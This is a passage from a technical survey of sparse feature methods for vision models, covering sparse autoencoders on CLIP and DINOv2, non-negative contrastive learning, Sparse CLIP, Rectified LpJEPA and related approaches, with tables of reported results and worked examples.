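| Matryoshka, more weight on small limits | 83% | 0.007 | 98.7% | 4 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that their design offers the best tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction. It has very few dead latents, but 83% zeros still leaves about 1,050 active latents per image, more than the 768 coordinates of the embedding itself. TopK with K = 256 preserves predictions equally well. The shares of zeros listed for TopK don't match the stated values of K, since 64 and 256 active latents out of 6,144 would leave 99% and 96% zeros. If those limits applied in the test, TopK was sparser than the table shows, so it may be the better choice here for someone who wants to read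 an image's code.

### Adding a penalty to TopK

TopK was meant to replace the L1 penalty, but the two can be used together. An activation that TopK discards has no effect on the reconstruction, so training does little to shrink it. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) tested two penalties on the activations before the selection. The first is an L1 penalty on only the discarded activations. In the example, it would push the first patch's lettering activation of 1 toward zero without penalizing fur or wheel. The second is the ratio ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂ from Hoyer's formula. For the first patch it is 6/√14 ≈ 1.60, and its square, 2.57, is a rough count of the effectively active latents.

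They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the image embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP2 (a later model that, like CLIP, learns from images and texts) and a ViT trained on class labels. They measured monosemanticity as the average similarity of the images that activate a latent, weighted by how strongly each image activates it. Class purity is the share of those images that belong to their most common class. The table gives their ImageNet results for K = 64, in the order no penalty / first penalty / second penalty.

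| Encoder | R² | Monosemanticity | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.824 / 0.824 / 0.826 | 0.464 / 0.505 / 0.483 | 0.150 / 0.207 / 0.164 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.827 / 0.828 / 0.830 | 0.576 / 0.591 / 0.575 | 0.240 / 0.267 / 0.242 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.808 / 0.810 / 0.824 | 0.239 / 0.309 / 0.289 | 0.127 / 0.174 / 0.156 |

The first penalty improved both scores for every encoder without worsening the reconstruction, though the gain for SigLIP2 was small. Jacquier and colleagues chose λ to maximise monosemanticity on validation images, so the increase in that score is partly due to this choice. Class purity is a useful second check because it uses labels.

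With the second penalty, a linear classifier on the CLIP codes needed far fewer of the strongest latents to get close to its final accuracy, which was about 82% with or without the penalty. The choice of K still mattered a lot. Raising K from 32 to 128 on CLIP without a penalty improved R² from 0.775 to 0.873 but lowered monosemanticity from 0.498 to 0.424.

### Testing features by intervention

A latent that responds to blue feathers may still play no part in how a model recognises a blue jay. Stevens and colleagues test this by changing the latent and running the rest of the model. They encode the activation, record the reconstruction error x − x̂, change one or more entries of the code, decode it and add the error back. The result simplifies to

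x′ = x + W_dec (z′ − z)

When the SAE's reconstruction error is added back, setting one latent to zero subtracts only its atom multiplied by its activation. Without the added error, the model's output could change just because the SAE reconstructs imperfectly.

One study used a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents on layer 11 of CLIP, and a linear classifier for 200 bird species that was 79.9% accurate. Suppressing a "blue feathers" latent in a picture of a blue jay changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed another prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. On DINOv2, suppressing a "sand" latent in all patches of a beach picture made a segmentation classifier relabel the sand as earth or water, while the other regions stayed nearly the same. Suppressing a "car" latent in a street scene also removed a van from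 the labels, so the latent covered more than cars.

These examples are strong evidence that the chosen directions affect the output in those images. But Stevens and colleagues found the latents by hand and give no success rate over many images. Comparing these effects with those of same-sized changes in random directions would also help show how specific they are.

They also compared what CLIP and DINOv2 represent. One CLIP latent responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes, and another to Brazilian landmarks and the Brazilian flag. The closest DINOv2 latents didn't match these concepts consistently. CLIP's training on captions is a plausible reason for the difference, since captions group images that look different but have the same meaning. However, DINOv2 could also represent these concepts without its SAE finding a single latent for each, because the SAE may have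 split a concept across several latents.

### How adaptation changes the use of concepts

Lim and colleagues used SAEs to study what happens when CLIP is adapted to a new task. Their PatchSAE has 49,152 latents and encodes all tokens from layer 11. They first checked how much class information the latents contain. Replacing the layer's output with the full reconstruction lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 68.25% to 64.82%, and setting all latents to zero lowered it to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Removing the latents that fired most often for a class reduced accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random latents had little effect unless many were removed.

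They then compared CLIP with MaPLe, a method that adds learned tokens to CLIP's inputs and early layers without changing its weights. For each class, they counted how many of the most active latents stayed the same, dropped out or became newly active. The table shows the average counts per class for four of their eleven datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Stayed | Dropped out | Newly active |
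|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.9% → 73.8% | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Flowers102 | 56.3% → 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.1% → 75.2% | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% → 73.1% | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |

On Flowers102, adaptation raised accuracy by 32 percentage points but hardly changed which latents were active. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. EuroSAT is the clear exception, perhaps because satellite images differ so much from ordinary photographs.

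Two features of the method make this result somewhat more likely. MaPLe leaves CLIP's weights frozen, and an SAE trained on the original CLIP may have no latent for a concept that appears only after adaptation. To address the second, Lim and colleagues repeated the masking experiments with an SAE trained on an adapted model and found consistent results. They leave full fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights, to future work.

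### Features across layers and categories

Joseph and colleagues released SAEs for every layer of CLIP and DINO, which lets researchers follow information through the network. In CLIP, the share of latents that ever activate on the CLS token rises in deeper layers, while the share that activate on patches falls. Joseph and colleagues interpret this as information moving from the patches to the CLS token. TopK SAEs with K = 64 and K = 128 still had polysemantic latents, and the researchers suggest that vision models may need a higher K.

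They also found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions sometimes lowers CLIP's loss, especially for the CLS token in late layers. The SAE may be removing noise, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better representation. Lim and colleagues report a similar drop for PatchSAE, from 1.962 to 1.885, but the same reconstruction reduced zero-shot accuracy by more than three points.

Olson and colleagues tested whether SAE codes are useful inputs to a classifier. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on datasets that show the same kinds of objects in different styles or in images that are harder to classify.

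| Input to the classifier | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Hard photographs | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2% | 75.0% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| SAE on DINOv2 | 83.8% | 75.5% | 63.4% | 61.8% | 66.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 70.2% | 53.5% | 42.1% | 57.5% |
| SAE on CLIP | 81.9% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 55.8% |

The codes gave mixed results on generalisation, although the paper describes them as improving it. Accuracy on artistic renditions fell for both models, by almost nine points for DINOv2. With a ResNet, the SAE code was worse on all five datasets. The SAEs were trained on ImageNet photographs, and their dictionaries may lack directions that matter for paintings and cartoons.

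In the same study, Olson and colleagues looked for latents that match general categories in WordNet, a database that arranges the ImageNet classes in a hierarchy. For each latent, they found the smallest category containing all the classes it responds to, and measured what share of that category's classes activate it. Across 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 SAE latents (about 0.1%) covered more than 99% of their category, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of the model's 61,440 original coordinates. In one late layer, 90 latents each covered several classes completely, including latents for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. A latent for a colour or texture would score badly on this test even if it were easy to interpret.

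### Concepts in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied a single DINOv2 model in more detail. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with 32,000 atoms and an average of eight active latents per token. They required every atom to be a weighted average of real activations, which is meant to make results more consistent across training runs. The SAE explained over 88% of the variance.

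Fel and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the original activations to find out which latents each task uses. They scored each latent by multiplying its average activation by its atom's alignment with the classifier's weights. Different tasks relied on different latents. For segmentation, the 50 most important latents all responded to object borders. For depth estimation, they edited images to remove shadows, outlines or fine texture, and found three groups of latents that responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture.

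Some of the most important latents for classifying rabbits, foxes and cats were active everywhere except on the animal. They stopped responding when the animal was removed from the picture, so they don't simply detect background. Anyone who looked only at a heatmap would probably conclude that the model relies on the background. The location of an activation can therefore differ from the part of the image that causes it.

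This DINOv2 model also has four extra tokens, called register tokens, that do not correspond to any image patch. Hundreds of latents responded only to register tokens, and these latents tended to represent properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or lens effects. Only one latent responded exclusively to the CLS token.

Some findings fit poorly with the idea that activations are sums of a few nearly independent directions. Three latents were active throughout the dataset and encoded whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Many atoms were more similar to one another than random vectors would be. Others pointed in almost opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. Since SAE activations can't be negative, a property with two opposite ends needs two latents.

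Fel and colleagues propose that each token is instead a sum of several weighted averages, for example one over kinds of animal, one over colours and one over positions. This fits how attention works, since each head computes a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. In a test of the idea, ten reference points per image reconstructed that image's tokens about as well as the SAE did, but the points were fitted to each image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. They call the evidence compatible with their hypothesis, not proof of it. If they are right, an SAE may need many separate atoms to approximate one continuous region.

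### How dictionaries can misrepresent concepts

The sparsest accurate code can differ from the one a person would choose. In feature splitting, for example, several narrow latents replace one general latent. A small dictionary might have one latent for dogs, while a larger one has separate latents for poodles, terriers and dogs seen from behind. Each may be easy to interpret, but someone looking for "dog" has to find them all. Dictionary size therefore affects how well latents agree with human annotations.

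In absorption, the general latent remains in the dictionary but fails to activate on some examples of its concept. Suppose that "dog" and "spotted" have atoms g and s of length 1 at right angles. An accurate code for a Dalmatian activates both at 1, with an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2. If the dictionary also contains the atom (g + s)/√2, activating it at √2 ≈ 1.41 gives the same reconstruction with an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 1.41. The "dog" latent can then be inactive on Dalmatians but still activate on other dogs. Someone who checked only the images that activate it most would see only dogs and miss the gap. David Chanin and colleagues documented absorption in language models in 2024, where latents for words beginning with a certain letter failed to activate on particular words because more specific latents activated instead.

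Composition merges separate concepts that often appear together. If most surfboards in the training images are on waves, a single latent for "surfboard on a wave" can represent them with fewer active latents than separate ones for surfboards and waves. That latent may then respond weakly to a surfboard in a shop, or lead an observer to report a wave that isn't there. The Dalmatian example also reduces the number of active latents, but here neither concept is a kind of the other. A sparsity penalty or a tight limit on active latents can encourage both errors, so a lower L0 isn't automatically better.

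Dead latents waste capacity. In an SAE trained only on photographs of pets, a latent whose initial direction happened to match aircraft cockpits might never activate, so it would get no gradient from the reconstruction to move it toward something useful. Jacquier and colleagues use one remedy, an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Penalties can make the problem worse. They apply theirs only to latents that TopK selected at least once in the current batch. When they removed this restriction from the first penalty, with K = 32 on CLIP and another large image collection, Open Images, the number of dead latents rose from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

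Finally, some information never enters the code. In the worked example, the SAE left only 1.7% of the variance unexplained but lost all the lettering in the first patch. A small sign in a street scene could be lost in the same way, because it contributes little to the total variance even if the answer to a question about the picture depends on it. Stevens and colleagues add the reconstruction error back, which preserves such details for the rest of the model but limits what an intervention can show. Setting the lettering latent to zero in that patch would change nothing, because it was already zero and the model would still receive the lettering through the error term.

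## Encoders trained to produce sparse features

An encoder whose own output is sparse has no reconstruction error in which a small sign could get lost, but it may still fail to represent the sign if representing it doesn't lower the training loss. Most methods in this family make the output sparse by ending the network with a ReLU, and it isn't obvious why such a small change should produce readable features.

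### Why ordinary contrastive features have no preferred axes

An explanation comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*. They start from a weakness of contrastive losses such as CLIP's, which depend on the vectors f(x) and f(x′) of two inputs only through their inner product. If R is a rotation matrix, then

(R f(x)) · (R f(x′)) = f(x) · f(x′)

so rotating all the vectors together leaves the loss unchanged. As in a transformer's residual stream, training therefore has no reason to prefer one set of coordinates to another.

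Suppose an encoder represents a picture of a dog as (1, 0) and a picture of a car as (0, 1), so each coordinate stands for one thing. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their lengths are still 1 and their inner product is still 0, so a loss that depends only on these values stays the same. But the second coordinate is now 0.71 for both pictures, and the first differs only in sign.

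Requiring non-negative entries rules out the rotated version. The only change that preserves the lengths, the angle and the signs is swapping the two coordinates, which alters their order but not their meaning.

The rule works here because each picture lies exactly on an axis. If the vectors were (0.9, 0.44) and (0.44, 0.9), rotating them by up to 26 degrees either way would produce no negative entries. Non-negativity therefore fixes the axes only if some images activate only one feature. Wang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique under such a condition.

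### Contrastive learning as matrix factorisation

They also show that a non-negative contrastive loss solves an NMF problem. The proof uses a loss from earlier work by Jeff HaoChen and colleagues, known as the spectral contrastive loss:

L = −2 E[f(x) · f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x) · f(x⁻))²]

Here x and x⁺ are two augmented versions of the same picture, such as two crops with altered colours, and x⁻ is an augmented version of an independently drawn picture. The first term rewards similar vectors for the matching pair, and the second penalises any nonzero inner product for the unrelated pair.

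Let P(x) be the probability of drawing the augmented image x, and P(x, x′) the probability of drawing x and x′ as a matching pair. The normalised co-occurrence matrix Ā has the entries P(x, x′)/√(P(x)P(x′)). If F is a matrix with the rows √P(x) · f(x), then

‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² = Σ [P(x, x′)/√(P(x)P(x′)) − √(P(x)P(x′)) · f(x) · f(x′)]²

Multiplying out the square gives three sums. The sum of the squared entries of Ā doesn't depend on the encoder. The cross term, −2 Σ P(x, x′) f(x) · f(x′), is the first term of the loss, and the remaining sum, Σ P(x)P(x′)(f(x) · f(x′))², is the second. Minimising the loss therefore means factorising Ā. If f has no negative entries, the problem becomes symmetric NMF, which is called symmetric because the same matrix F appears on both sides of the product.

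Earlier interpretability work used NMF to factorise a table of activations from a trained model. Here, the table records how often two augmented images come from the same picture. This table is too large to write out in full, but training only requires sampling pairs from it.

A miniature version shows where the sparsity comes from. Take one photograph of a dog and one of a car, equally likely, with two equally likely crops of each. Every crop has P(x) = 1/4. Two crops of the same photograph, or a crop and itself, have P(x, x′) = 1/8, and crops of different photographs have 0. Dividing by √(1/4 · 1/4) = 1/4 gives

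Ā =
½ ½ 0 0
½ ½ 0 0
0 0 ½ ½
0 0 ½ ½

A non-negative F with two columns reproduces this matrix exactly if its rows are (0.71, 0), (0.71, 0), (0, 0.71) and (0, 0.71). Dividing the rows by √P(x) = 1/2 gives the encoder's outputs, (1.41, 0) for both dog crops and (0, 1.41) for both car crops. Each code has one active entry, although the loss contains no sparsity penalty. The loss pushes the inner product of unrelated images' codes to zero. Because non-negative codes have no negative products to cancel positive ones, their inner product is zero only if they share no active coordinate.

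In the general result, each feature corresponds to a latent class c, a group from which training draws matching pairs. For image x, an ideal encoder gives that feature the value P(c|x)/√P(c). An image that clearly belongs to one class has one active feature, and an ambiguous image has several. The result assumes that the two images in a matching pair are drawn independently from the same latent class. Critics have called this unrealistic, since real pairs are two versions of a single picture. Wang and colleagues reply that latent classes can be much finer than the labels in a dataset, for example one type of car. In the extreme case, every picture is its own class, which would make the features useless as concepts. Real encoders have far fewer features than training pictures, so similar pictures have to share some.

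### What the constraint changes in practice

Wang and colleagues experimented mostly with SimCLR, a contrastive method that pairs two augmented versions of each image and uses a cross-entropy loss similar to CLIP's. SimCLR places a small network, the projector, between the encoder and the loss. They added a ReLU after the projector and changed nothing else.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, about 90% of the entries for each picture were then zero, while ordinary SimCLR features had almost no zeros. Class purity was also higher, meaning that the pictures that activated a feature more often belonged to a single class.

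To test the theory more directly, they formed the matching pairs from different CIFAR-10 pictures of the same class, which gave ten known latent classes. Most of the activation fell on ten features, as the theory predicts.

The ReLU also produced dead features, in one case 86 of 512. A feature that is negative for every picture gets no gradient through a ReLU. GELU is a smooth function close to ReLU that still passes some gradient for negative inputs. Using its gradient in place of the ReLU's increased the variety of features on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but worked less well than a plain ReLU on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

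They also compared the ReLU with an L1 penalty, using the spectral loss on CIFAR-10. Linear-probe accuracy was 88.6% with the ReLU, 87.2% with the L1 penalty and 88.0% for the unconstrained features. The ReLU features had 69.7% zeros, and the L1 features had 0.03%. An L1 penalty can produce exact zeros when an optimiser sets each entry directly, but here the entries are outputs of a network, and gradient steps can make them small without making them zero. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for using a ReLU than against L1 penalties in general.

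Accuracy differs between the encoder's output and the projector's. Researchers usually discard the projector after training and use the encoder's output, which gives better results on other tasks. On ImageNet-100, a linear probe on this output improved from 68.7% to 69.4%. But the encoder's output comes before the ReLU that makes the features sparse, so this result shows only that the sparsity constraint didn't damage the earlier layers. On the sparse projector output, accuracy improved from 66.8% to 68.9% with all 2,048 features.

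Keeping only the 512 sparse features with the highest average activation left accuracy at 68.9%, while keeping 512 random ones lowered it to 64.3%. For ordinary SimCLR, 512 random features gave 66.2%. Dense training had spread the information so evenly that almost any quarter of the features was enough, whereas the sparse code held most of it in features that one can identify from activations alone, and the others added little. On a measure of how much information a feature provides beyond the rest, the 100 best sparse features scored 3.87 and the 100 best dense ones 0.69, but the averages over all features were almost equal, at 0.48 for sparse and 0.47 for dense.

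### Sparse CLIP adds width

Wang and colleagues extended the proof to image-text pairs, where the factorisation has one matrix for images and another for texts, but left experiments on such pairs to others. Qin and colleagues first tried to make CLIP sparse with the usual parts of an SAE, including a reconstruction loss and TopK. They found that it was enough to make two simpler changes, adding a ReLU after CLIP's final projection and making the projection much wider. The resulting model, Sparse CLIP, keeps CLIP's contrastive loss and has no decoder. Its dimensions get their meaning from training, whereas an earlier approach by Chen and colleagues tied each dimension to a word from a fixed vocabulary.

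The design was chosen using small ViT-B/32 models trained on 15 million image-text pairs for 30 epochs. Their representations had 16,384 dimensions instead of the usual 512, except in experiments that varied the width.

Greater width and non-negativity improved zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet only when combined. With a ReLU but the usual 512 dimensions, accuracy was lower than for ordinary CLIP. Widening the representation raised accuracy with a ReLU but not without one. A plausible reason is that a non-negative vector can't use positive and negative values of a coordinate to represent different things, so it needs more coordinates to make the same distinctions. As width increased, the number of active features per image levelled off, so the share of active features kept falling.

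A ReLU also gave much better accuracy than an L1 penalty or TopK with K = 512. Both cut the number of active features sharply from the start of training, while with the ReLU it fell gradually. Qin and colleagues suggest that early sparsity limits what the model can learn. This would also explain why TopK works well in SAEs, which are trained on the activations of an encoder that has already finished learning. But they tested only one value of K, and lowering K gradually might have worked better.

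Sparsity could be controlled through the logit scale, a learned number by which CLIP multiplies every cosine similarity before the softmax. Training normally increases this number up to a cap. Lowering the cap reduced the number of active features, but accuracy fell substantially at a cap of 20.

Qin and colleagues have no complete explanation for this effect, but one possibility follows from the loss. Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its own caption and 0.3 with a wrong one. At a scale of 50, the softmax gives the right caption e^(50 × 0.2) ≈ 22,000 times the weight of the wrong one. At a scale of 20, the ratio is only e^(20 × 0.2) ≈ 55, which is small when a batch contains tens of thousands of wrong captions. At the lower scale, the model therefore has to push the wrong similarities closer to zero. With non-negative vectors, this is possible only if they share fewer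 active features.

### Accuracy and cost of Sparse CLIP

Qin and colleagues trained the full-size models, which use a ViT-L/14, on 2.2 billion image-text pairs from MetaCLIP for about six epochs. They widened the representation 72-fold, from 768 to 55,296 dimensions. The main model caps the logit scale at 50, and the sparser version caps it at 40. The table compares both with a dense CLIP baseline. All classification results are zero-shot.

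| Test | Dense baseline | Sparse CLIP | Sparser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| New photographs (ImageNet-v2) | 71.5% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 75.9% | 77.2% | 76.8% |
| Hard photographs (ImageNet-A) | 67.8% | 71.9% | 70.9% |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| Sketches | 67.1% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
| Average of these six | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
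| Average of six fine-grained tests | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Objects cut out of COCO photographs | 53.3% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Finding the right COCO image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the right caption for a COCO image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

These results contradict the common belief that sparse training must greatly reduce accuracy. They are weaker evidence that it improves accuracy. The half-point gain in the first average comes entirely from the hard photographs. Without them, the dense model would lead by 76.6% to 76.4%. The results also have no error estimates, so small differences may not appear in another training run.

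The loss in retrieval is more consistent. Captions for the photographs in COCO often mention several things, such as a man, a dog and a bench. Qin and colleagues suspect that Sparse CLIP mostly encodes the main subject of a picture, because few features are active and the logit scale is low. This would fit the good results on objects cut out of their surroundings. If so, a short, readable list of features may leave out part of the scene.

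They also connected the encoders to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tested the combinations on four sets of questions about images. Sparse CLIP scored 1.2 to 2.4 points higher than the dense baseline on three of them and 0.8 points lower on the fourth, which is about diagrams. The sparser version scored 3.4 points higher than the baseline on diagrams, so there is no clear pattern by type of question.

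The wider projection has 768 × 55,296 ≈ 42 million weights, which add 14% to the image encoder's parameters. Qin and colleagues leave open whether the gains come from sparsity or from these extra parameters. In their small-scale experiments, extra width without a ReLU didn't improve accuracy, which is some evidence that the extra parameters alone don't explain the gains. Training a dense model with an equally wide projection on all 2.2 billion pairs would settle the question.

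Memory limits the width of the vectors more than the number of parameters does. The loss compares every image in a batch with every text, so the graphics processors must exchange all their vectors. For a batch of 32,768 pairs, the image vectors alone contain about 1.8 billion numbers, compared with 25 million at the usual width. A 72-fold expansion was the largest that fit on processors with 80 GB of memory.

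### Setting the sparsity in advance

Researchers learn how sparse a Sparse CLIP model is only after training it. Kuang and colleagues instead choose a target distribution for the features and train the encoder to match it. Their method, Rectified LpJEPA, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that learns by giving two views of the same image similar representations. Like DINO, JEPAs need a safeguard against collapsing to a constant output. In Rectified LpJEPA, the target distribution prevents this collapse because it requires the features to vary.

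The method builds on LeJEPA, by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, which uses a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction as the target for its features. This distribution produces no exact zeros and stays the same under any rotation, so LeJEPA's coordinates are as arbitrary as those of an ordinary contrastive model. Kuang and colleagues apply a ReLU to the features and use a target distribution that has also been passed through a ReLU. This target has many exact zeros and changes when rotated.

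Training compares the features with the target as follows:

1. The encoder, a projector and a ReLU turn a batch of pictures into non-negative vectors.
2. The program draws equally many vectors from the target distribution.
3. It picks a random direction and projects both sets onto it, which gives two lists of numbers.
4. It sorts both lists and averages the squared differences between numbers of the same rank.
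5. It repeats this for many directions, 8,192 in the main experiments, and averages the results.

The procedure relies on Harald Cramér and Herman Wold's theorem that two distributions are identical if and only if their projections match in every direction. The full loss adds the squared distance between the representations of the two views.

The target determines the expected number of active entries. In the Gaussian case, the formula given earlier for random codes applies, with μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation before the ReLU:

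E[L0] = d · Φ(μ/σ)

With μ/σ = −1, a coordinate is active only when it lies more than one standard deviation above its mean. This happens with probability Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159, so about 16% of coordinates are active, or 325 of 2,048. A ratio of 0 gives 50%, and −2 gives 2.3%. The method also has a parameter p that sets the shape of the distribution, where p = 2 gives the Gaussian and p = 1 gives the Laplace, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

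Kuang and colleagues report that measured sparsity closely follows the formula, but some of their ImageNet-100 results deviate from it. For the Gaussian target with σ = 1, the formula predicts 84% active entries at μ = 1, 50% at μ = 0 and 0.6% at μ = −2.5, while the trained models had 87%, 73% and 2.2%. One likely cause is that replacing a zero with a tiny positive value hardly changes a projection, but L0 counts the entry as active. The parameters control the direction and rough size of changes in sparsity, but not the exact number of active entries.

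The ReLU has to be part of the training. Applying a ReLU afterwards to features trained on a target without one sharply reduced accuracy.

### How much sparsity the features tolerate

Kuang and colleagues trained models with many values of μ and p on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Accuracy declined slowly as the share of zeros increased and dropped sharply only beyond about 95%. They then compared methods on ImageNet-100 by training a ResNet-50 encoder with each for 1,000 epochs. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on the encoder output and on the projector output that follows it, which is the sparse vector in the sparse methods.

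| Method | Active entries | Accuracy on projector output | Accuracy on encoder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 100% | 77.9% | 83.4% |
| Non-negative contrastive learning | 0.85% | 76.9% | 82.6% |
| LeJEPA | 100% | 79.5% | 84.8% |
| Rectified LpJEPA, p = 2, μ = 0 | 73% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Rectified LpJEPA, p = 2, μ = −2.5 | 2.2% | 67.8% | 82.0% |
| Rectified LpJEPA, p = 1, μ = −3 | 0.98% | 71.9% | 82.7% |

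Rectified LpJEPA was most accurate when nearly three quarters of its entries were active. With about 1% active, it scored five points lower than non-negative contrastive learning on the sparse output. It also scored lower on CIFAR-100 with about 5% active, reaching 59.1% compared with 61.9% for non-negative contrastive learning. The older method gives better results for very sparse codes but offers less control over their sparsity.

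The comparison also independently tests Wang and colleagues' finding that non-negativity improves accuracy. With longer training and a larger network, non-negativity lowered accuracy by about one point on ImageNet-100 and barely changed it on CIFAR-100. Each ImageNet-100 result comes from a single training run, so the safest conclusion is that the constraint has little effect on accuracy.

Very sparse targets reduced accuracy more on other datasets. Kuang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the encoder outputs for six further datasets, using 10% of the labels. For p = 1, average accuracy was 50.3% at μ = 0 but only 29.7% at μ = −3. Sparsity alone can't explain this drop, because non-negative contrastive learning had a similar share of active entries and averaged 49.1%. The two methods may differ because a contrastive loss lets each feature be as rare as the concept it represents,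 while Rectified LpJEPA pushes all features toward the same frequency, even though concepts in real images are not equally common.

One example resembles what Qin and colleagues suspect about Sparse CLIP. Given a picture of a tabby cat in front of a laptop, the dense SimCLR model retrieved pictures of both cats and laptops. Most sparse models retrieved mainly cats, and Rectified LpJEPA with μ = −3 retrieved almost only laptops. When the researchers cropped the picture to the cat, the same model retrieved cats, so it could represent the cat alone but not together with the laptop.

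The results on the full ImageNet dataset cover only short training of 100 epochs and a target with p = 1 and μ = 0, for which the formula predicts 50% active entries. Rectified LpJEPA was compared with VICReg, a dense method that keeps each feature's variance high and the correlations between features low. With random directions only, Rectified LpJEPA reached 58.0% accuracy on the encoder output, compared with 60.5% for VICReg. Adding the directions in which the features varied together raised this to 60.6%, and accuracy on the projector output was 48.8%, compared with 46.2% for VICReg. These results suggest that the method works on a larger dataset, but they don't show that highly sparse codes do.

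Kuang and colleagues also found that the features are more statistically independent than those of VICReg. Independence may make features easier to interpret, since each can be understood without the others, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them matches a concept a person would recognise.

### Training a sparse layer on a frozen encoder

Training a new encoder is expensive, and Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, take a route between the two families. Their method, Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR), leaves the encoder frozen and trains a TopK SAE on its output. Besides reconstructing the original vector, the sparse code has to distinguish each image from the others in the batch:

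L = L_reconstruction + γ · L_contrastive

CSR is a post-hoc method by the definition used so far, because it doesn't change the encoder. But an ordinary SAE is trained only for reconstruction, while CSR also trains its code for a task, as a sparsely trained encoder does. CSR therefore describes the original model less faithfully if the contrastive loss favours features that help tell images apart over others that the model represents equally strongly.

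Wen and colleagues want codes that are quick to search, so they measure accuracy and speed rather than how easily people can interpret the codes. They mainly compare CSR with Matryoshka Representation Learning, which trains a whole encoder so that the first 8, 16 or more coordinates of its output can serve as shorter representations. CSR keeps the code long but lets only a few entries be active. In nearest-neighbour matching on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, CSR was more accurate than Matryoshka at every number of active entries, by over 20 points at the lowest settings. Training CSR took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

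A comparison with an SAE trained without the contrastive term shows the term's effect. The table shows how often the right match was among the top five results on COCO, using a ViT-B/16 trained on images and text. The dense model scored 74.4% for image-to-text retrieval and 86.5% for text-to-image retrieval.

| Active entries | Image to text, SAE | Image to text, CSR | Text to image, SAE | Text to image, CSR |
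|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 71.2% | 71.4% | 82.6% | 83.5% |
| 128 | 64.7% | 69.3% | 76.7% | 81.0% |
| 64 | 56.3% | 62.8% | 69.5% | 78.1% |

The contrastive term made little difference with 256 active entries, but with 64 it recovered at least a third of the accuracy that the SAE had lost. A code with few active entries can't preserve everything, so it matters more which information the training loss leads it to keep. The term also reduced the number of dead latents when only 8 to 32 entries were active, although many remained in the experiments with images and text.

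Wen and colleagues justify the contrastive term with the theory of non-negative contrastive learning, but the term only loosely matches that theory. In their formula, the matching partner of each code is the code itself, so the term pushes different images apart without pulling related ones together. Applied literally, the theory would then imply that every image is a separate class. The improvement in retrieval doesn't show that CSR's latents correspond to groups of similar images.

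A follow-up, *CSRv2* (2026), fine-tunes the whole network instead of keeping the encoder frozen. It also adds a contrastive loss that uses labels, and starts with many active entries before gradually lowering the limit. This schedule fits the finding from Sparse CLIP that early sparsity hurts learning. *CSRv2* reports that dead features fell from 80% to 20%, and that ImageNet accuracy improved over CSR by 4% with four active entries and by 6% with two. Because several parts of the method changed at once, these results don't show how much the gradual limit contributed.

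## Separating what an image shows from where it shows it

A sparse code for a whole image can indicate that the picture contains a dog and grass without indicating where they are. Codes for individual patches give the locations, but they repeat the description of the grass in every patch that shows it. Another option is to describe each thing once and store its location separately. If the dog moves to the right, only its stored location has to change.

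### Earlier methods

In ordinary sparse coding, each atom matches an edge at one position, so shifting an image by a few pixels activates different atoms. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Invariant Representations* (Gregor and LeCun, 2011) added a second sparse layer that tolerates such shifts. Gregor and LeCun moved a 20 × 20 pixel window across photographs in small steps, computed a sparse code at each of three successive positions and added up the codes' absolute values. The second layer learned which first-layer atoms tend to be active together, and many of its units responded to edges of similar orientation at several positions.

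Another test used artificial images, each containing lines of only one of four orientations, with ten possible positions per orientation. The first layer learned units for individual lines. In the second layer, only four units became active, one for each orientation, and these indicate a line's orientation but not its position.

*Stacked What-Where Auto-encoders* (Zhao, Mathieu and colleagues, 2015) describes a network that stores the value of an activation separately from its location. The network uses max-pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in each region of a feature map, and this value is the "what". The network also saves its position, the "where", which a decoder uses to put the value back in the right place. When the researchers shifted handwritten digits by three pixels, the "where" changed roughly in proportion to the shift and the "what" hardly changed. This separation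 works only within a pooling region, because a stroke that moves into the next region activates a different unit.

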